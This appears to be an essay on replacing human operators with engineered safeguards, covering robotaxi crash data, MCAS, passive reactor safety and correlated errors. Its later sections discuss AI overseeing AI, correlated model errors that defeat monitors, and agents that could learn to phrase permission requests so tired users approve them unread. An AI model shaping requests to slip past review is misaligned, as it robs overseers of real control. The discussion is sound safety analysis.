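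By the middle of January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA. The electric-vehicle news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own estimate is that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. Electrek's comparison is unfair to the robotaxis, because their operators must report even the lightest contact, while most drivers do not report a scrape. Of the Waymo crashes that the company analysed for severity, 41% changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

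But nearly all of those Tesla miles had a monitor aboard. If the monitors prevented any crashes, the cars would have crashed more without them, and nobody outside Tesla can estimate how much more. A falling crash rate after January would not show that the cars are as safe without monitors, because Tesla also chooses which cars and streets go without one and keeps changing its software. Without a count of the mistakes the monitors caught, outsiders can judge the removal only by the crashes that follow it.

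### A fault in every car at once

Waymo's record shows clearly that the driver's own errors, h, caused many everyday crashes, since far fewer happen without the driver. It is less informative about m, because remote staff, police, road workers and other drivers still catch some of the cars' failures, and nobody publishes how many. The rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles therefore applies to cars operating with these people's help. It is the right figure for deciding whether to allow more robotaxis on the same streets, but it would be too optimistic if the company cut its remote staff or the cars moved to places where nobody could step in.

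Reimer also told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so old miles may be of little use for judging the cars now on the road. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that separate groups would be too small to compare and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but it could hide a bad release for some time.

Rare failures are the larger gap in the safety record. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A driver would almost certainly have known that she was under the car. By then, Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver, and the company had published figures showing that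 they crashed less often than human drivers. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars because any of them could have made the same mistake.

A software fault can be present in thousands of cars at once, whereas a bad driver affects only one, which is why the 2026 recalls covered whole fleets. The faults behind those recalls showed up in a few cars at a time, so engineers or regulators could respond before anyone died. They would have no time to respond to a fault that made many cars dangerous at the same moment.

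Waymo's cars avoided an estimated 55 serious crashes over 271.3 million miles, which is about 16 months of driving at the pace of spring 2026. If a fleet-wide fault had a 5% chance of occurring over that distance, it would have to cause 1,100 serious crashes (55 ÷ 0.05), or about one for every four cars in the fleet, to cancel that benefit on average. An ordinary bad update would probably do much less damage before somebody stopped it.

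The 5% is invented, and miles driven cannot supply a real number, because the chance of a fleet-wide fault depends on how many software releases, power cuts and attempted attacks the fleet goes through. If Waymo had sent out 50 major releases without a disaster, the chance of a disaster per release could still be as high as 6%. Doubling the number of cars would double both the miles behind the crash comparison and the number of cars a bad release could reach, but it would not add any releases.

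## What can replace an operator

Metros run safely with nobody in the cab, and robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the objection's fourth premise fails in at least two domains. In both, engineers replaced the driver with other safeguards. How far such safeguards can replace an operator depends on the kind of failure they face and whether the machine has somewhere safe to stop.

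### Devices that contain failures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat human approval of every action as an extreme form of control. They expect it to fail in most settings because it gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without properly checking them or a less careful competitor wins the business. They point instead to methods that engineers in other fields already use.

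A fail-safe puts a machine into a harmless state when something fails. Electromagnets hold up the control rods in many nuclear reactors, so if the power fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. A circuit breaker halts operations when a measurement crosses a set limit. During the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, an automatic rule paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Redundancy means duplicating critical parts. Under least privilege, a program can reach only what its task requires, which limits the damage from a mistake. Auditors can test a system before it goes into use and at intervals afterwards, and staff can monitor it and step in only when it departs from its expected behaviour.

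Boeing's fix for MCAS combined several of these ideas. The software now compares two sensors instead of relying on one, and it stays off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. On all three flights with the fault, the two sensors disagreed widely, so the comparison would have kept MCAS off, while two of the three crews failed to contain the fault. When engineers understand a failure, a simple software check can be a better safeguard than a trained crew.

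Aguirre wants developers to show how good such safeguards are. In his view, a guarantee consists of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The strongest reason would be a formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program always has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. When Aguirre wrote the essay, engineers could write such proofs for fairly short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to make them possible for much longer programs. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs, so program length is becoming less of an obstacle.

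A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. MCAS moved the tail as Boeing had specified, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes. Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about proofs of AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they note that the formal definition of "safe" may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes.

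### Reactors that cool themselves

Nuclear engineers have gone furthest in relying on physical processes instead of operators. A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 7% of its full power, because fission products are still decaying. Most plants remove that heat with pumps that need electricity. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power and three reactor cores melted. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted.

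Westinghouse designed the AP1000, a large reactor of the common water-cooled type, to get through an accident without pumps or operators.

1. If normal cooling stops, hot water from the core rises to a heat exchanger inside a large tank of cold water. It cools, becomes denser and sinks back to the core, so the flow keeps itself going.
2. If a pipe breaks, other tanks push or drain water into the reactor while valves open in stages to release the pressure. Once the pressure is low enough, the large tank drains into the reactor by gravity.
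3. Steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof flows over the outside of the steel, and rising air carries the heat away.

Some valves still have to move, powered by batteries, by the flow of water, or by a mechanism that puts them in a safe position if they lose air pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the design. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* gives the standard for such plants as 72 hours without operator action or outside help. After that, staff may have to refill the tanks or start ordinary pumps. The design therefore gives operators three days to do a job they might otherwise have to do in minutes.

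Westinghouse also supplies the number that Aguirre asks for. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* puts the frequency of core damage from internal faults at full power at 2.41 in ten million per reactor-year, or about once in four million years of operation. That is about a hundredth of the figure for a typical plant of the same type. Even if the calculation gives no credit for operator actions, the AP1000 meets the NRC's goal of less than one event in 10,000 years, while according to the document "current plants may not". The evidence for this number is a model of 791 possible accident sequences. If five backup systems that the design does not count on for safety were all unavailable, the frequency would rise 31-fold and still meet the goal.

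The figure leaves out earthquakes, fires and floods, which Westinghouse assessed separately. The NRC's staff were also concerned that a valve might stick, because gravity and differences in density push water only weakly, and that engineers had little experience of running such systems. Tests reduced these uncertainties but did not remove them, so the NRC kept some oversight of the ordinary pumps and generators as a second line of defence. ENEA's *Valutazione della risposta di sistemi attivi e passivi*, an Italian study, calculated about the same risk in a total power failure for the AP1000 and for the EPR, a European reactor with powered emergency systems. A design without emergency pumps may depend less on people but be no safer than a good design that uses such pumps.

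In more direct tests, engineers in Japan stopped every gas circulator in a small test reactor and disabled the systems that control its chain reaction. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, they did this three times, once from 30 megawatts and once with the vessel's own cooling system off as well. In this design, the chain reaction slows as the core gets hotter. During the tests, it restarted by itself before the reactor settled, but JAEA, the Japanese agency that runs the reactor, reported that the fuel never passed its limit of 1,600°C.

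The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* describes a similar result in 2023 at a 200-megawatt plant in Shandong, where engineers switched off the active power supply and the reactors cooled down naturally. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, cautions that the reactor has inherently safe characteristics but is not inherently safe. The tests are still strong evidence that a machine can contain a severe failure without human action, at least for the failures the engineers chose to test.

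### Where there is nowhere safe to stop

A shut-down reactor can sit and cool, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so switching off a faulty system helps only if something else can fly the aircraft. Since 2020, US regulators have approved, for some small aircraft, a system that picks an airport and lands there if the pilot collapses. It needs working controls, engines and sensors, so it is better at replacing a pilot who has collapsed than one who is dealing with a damaged aircraft.

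A power grid has no safe state either, because supply and demand have to match every second. Devices called relays automatically disconnect an overloaded line, which protects it but moves its load onto others. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut off. Their load moved to other lines, relays eventually disconnected lines and power plants across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. Operators could have cut off some customers early to save the rest, but a software fault had silenced their alarms and they did not realise how bad things were.

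A state that is safe for one machine can become unsafe when many machines enter it at once, as happened when robotaxis waited for remote staff at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out. Engineers who test one machine at a time will not see this problem.

### Failures nobody planned for

Engineers can build a device to handle a failure only if they have thought of that failure. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The crew had no checklist for losing all three. Helped by an off-duty instructor who was aboard, they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up as it landed at Sioux City, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

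NASA then wrote software that steers by engine thrust alone, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11 airliner. Such a system could do what the DC-10's crew had improvised, and probably do it better, but nobody had put one in the plane because nobody expected to need it.

Whether a device is a better safeguard than an operator depends partly on the share of dangerous failures its designers did not foresee, so rescues like this do not show that the operator is better overall. Suppose a device catches 99% of the foreseen failures and none of the others. If 5% of dangerous failures are unforeseen, the device misses about 6% of the total (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05), which is better than the 10% that HSE gives as typical for an operator answering an alarm. If 20% are unforeseen, the device misses about 21% and the operator does better, provided that the operator also catches nine in ten of the unforeseen failures.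 Nobody knows the share in advance. We might expect it to be low in lifts and metros, where the surroundings hardly change, and higher on open roads.

Testing does not reliably uncover the missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant someone already suspected an infection.

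A system may also detect a hazard and leave it out of its report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second finding that could be life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked four AI models for all significant findings, they reported the second one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two OpenAI models mentioned the second finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and two Anthropic models did so in 48% and 53%. When Shin told the models to report only the nodule, none mentioned the second finding.

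Shin then tested three stronger models on 24 of the scenarios. Even under the narrow instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reported the second finding in at least 83% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5 never did. The behaviour therefore depends on how a company trains its models, and newer models may behave differently. The scans were short texts with obvious dangers, so the percentages will not apply in a hospital.

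The experiment tested general models on a narrow assignment. A detector that can only recognise nodules is more limited, since no change of instructions would make it report a collapsed lung. A radiologist can report one, although radiologists also miss things they are not looking for. Shin cites a study in which 83% of radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into a chest scan.

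A second AI model reread each description with an open instruction to flag any critical omission. It restored all 24 findings that the first model had left out, but it also raised a false alert on 3 of 24 scans with nothing to add. With only 24 omissions tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%, so a larger trial could show that it is no better than a typical operator.

### Safeguards that fail together

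The DC-10 had three hydraulic systems so that the loss of one or two would not matter, but they ran close together in the tail, and one broken engine disabled them all. Common-cause failures like this are the main reason adding safeguards helps less than it seems.

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If they are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of dangerous failures. Now suppose a tenth of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as the loss of a common power supply. That cause defeats both safeguards in 1% of failures. The remaining misses are independent and coincide in 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of failures, so together the safeguards miss about 1.8%.

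| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Failures that all miss, if independent | If a tenth of misses share a cause | If all misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

Dung and Mai use the ten-safeguard case to compare complete independence with complete overlap. The middle column shows that even a modest overlap sets a floor of 1%, which engineers can get below only by adding a different kind of safeguard. The AP1000's risk figures show the same pattern. The largest contributor is a blocked strainer in one water line, and the next largest are mostly common-cause failures, such as several valves of the same type failing to open.

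The same problem arises when one AI system checks another, because a checker that shares a mistake will approve it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. In software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write a program, defend it and test it for weaknesses, some defects will escape all three.

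As a check on a model, a person is only somewhat more independent than a second model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of three-person panels and AI models on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the overlap between the errors of people and models was 0.41, against 0.60 between a Claude and a Gemini model. If each safeguard missed 10% of failures and their errors overlapped this much, 4.7% of failures would get past both a person and a model, and 6.4% past both models, compared with 1% if the errors were unrelated. Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, so the overlap may be different in ordinary work.

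AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models were already old by 2026. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI forecasting errors are also positively correlated, and that instructing models to think differently from people seldom changed this. One likely reason is that models learn from what people write, including their mistakes.

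People also judge less independently once they see the machine's answer. On questions that the Claude model got wrong, Shi and colleagues' panels were right 37% of the time unaided, but only 21% when they could see a list of Claude's candidate answers. The suggestions made them more accurate on questions that Claude got right, so the loss barely showed in their overall score. The study did not separate the effect of the assistance from other differences between the conditions.

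A checker's independence may depend more on what it examines than on whether it is human. Shin's second model worked from the original description and a broader question. A hardware circuit like the one AECL added to the Therac-25 does not use the software's logic, so it cannot repeat the software's mistakes.

### Machines too fast or too good to overrule

Some failures are over before a person can act, so an operator cannot stop them, however well trained. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that engineers give the fast part of a job to a narrow automatic tool, as in reactor control, and leave people in charge of the job as a whole.

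Deciding what a person should do is harder when the machine is better at the whole job. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess engines have since become so strong that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to them.

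Overruling an engine that is rarely wrong can cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose an engine plays one bad move in 1,000. A player recognises half of the bad moves but also objects to 2% of the good ones and replaces them with something worse. Over 1,000 moves, the player prevents half a mistake on average and adds about 20, so h, the number of mistakes the operator introduces, is about 40 times the number prevented. A company that removed this operator would have far fewer mistakes.

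Chess is an unusually simple case because the engine has the exact position and the rules never change. MCAS could move the tail faster and more precisely than any pilot, but it was acting on a false reading, and the Lion Air captain who survived could tell from another instrument that the reading was false. A person who should never overrule a machine's choices may still be useful for noticing that its information is wrong, as a chess player could notice that the screen did not match the board.

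Outside chess, the evidence that people add little is mixed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude from a review of experiments that a person working with AI often does worse than the stronger of the two alone. The largest analysis they draw on covers 106 experiments, and the results vary greatly. Most of the experiments used older, simpler systems, and in most, people were making judgements with AI advice rather than guarding against a dangerous failure.

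If a new machine is too fast or too skilled for anyone to supervise, operators will prevent few of its accidents, so its accident record will be close to a fair measure of how it runs alone. But a company cannot use the record of an older, slower machine as evidence that the new one is safe, because operators had time to catch the older machine's failures.

### Operators in name only

Sometimes a company keeps the operator but gives that person no real chance to stop anything. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against trusting the machine too much, and override or disregard it. But an overseer with the authority to override a system may still fail to see when to use it. *Keeping an Eye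 on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, so requiring a human reviewer makes faulty algorithms look safe, which makes it easier for governments to adopt them.

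Mitchell and colleagues describe how this happens with AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. An agent repeatedly stops to ask its user for permission, and the user, who wants the task finished, soon approves the requests without reading them. The researchers call this approval fatigue and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, but its argument fits the evidence on complacency. They add that if developers count these approvals as signs of success when training the next version, they may teach the agent to make requests that are easier to approve without scrutiny.

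An operator like this distorts a safety case more than it distorts an accident record. Suppose a machine fails dangerously ten times in a million operations, and the company expects only one accident because it assumes that its reviewer misses one failure in ten. If the reviewer has stopped reading and misses nine in ten, there will be nine accidents. Removing the reviewer would raise the number only to ten, so the record already shows most of the machine's danger. The damage comes from decisions made before there is a record, when the company relies on the reviewer instead of paying for a better safeguard.

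Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to make human review a real check. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would address the loss of independence that Shi and colleagues measured. Managers could watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and could choose reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to first show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes.
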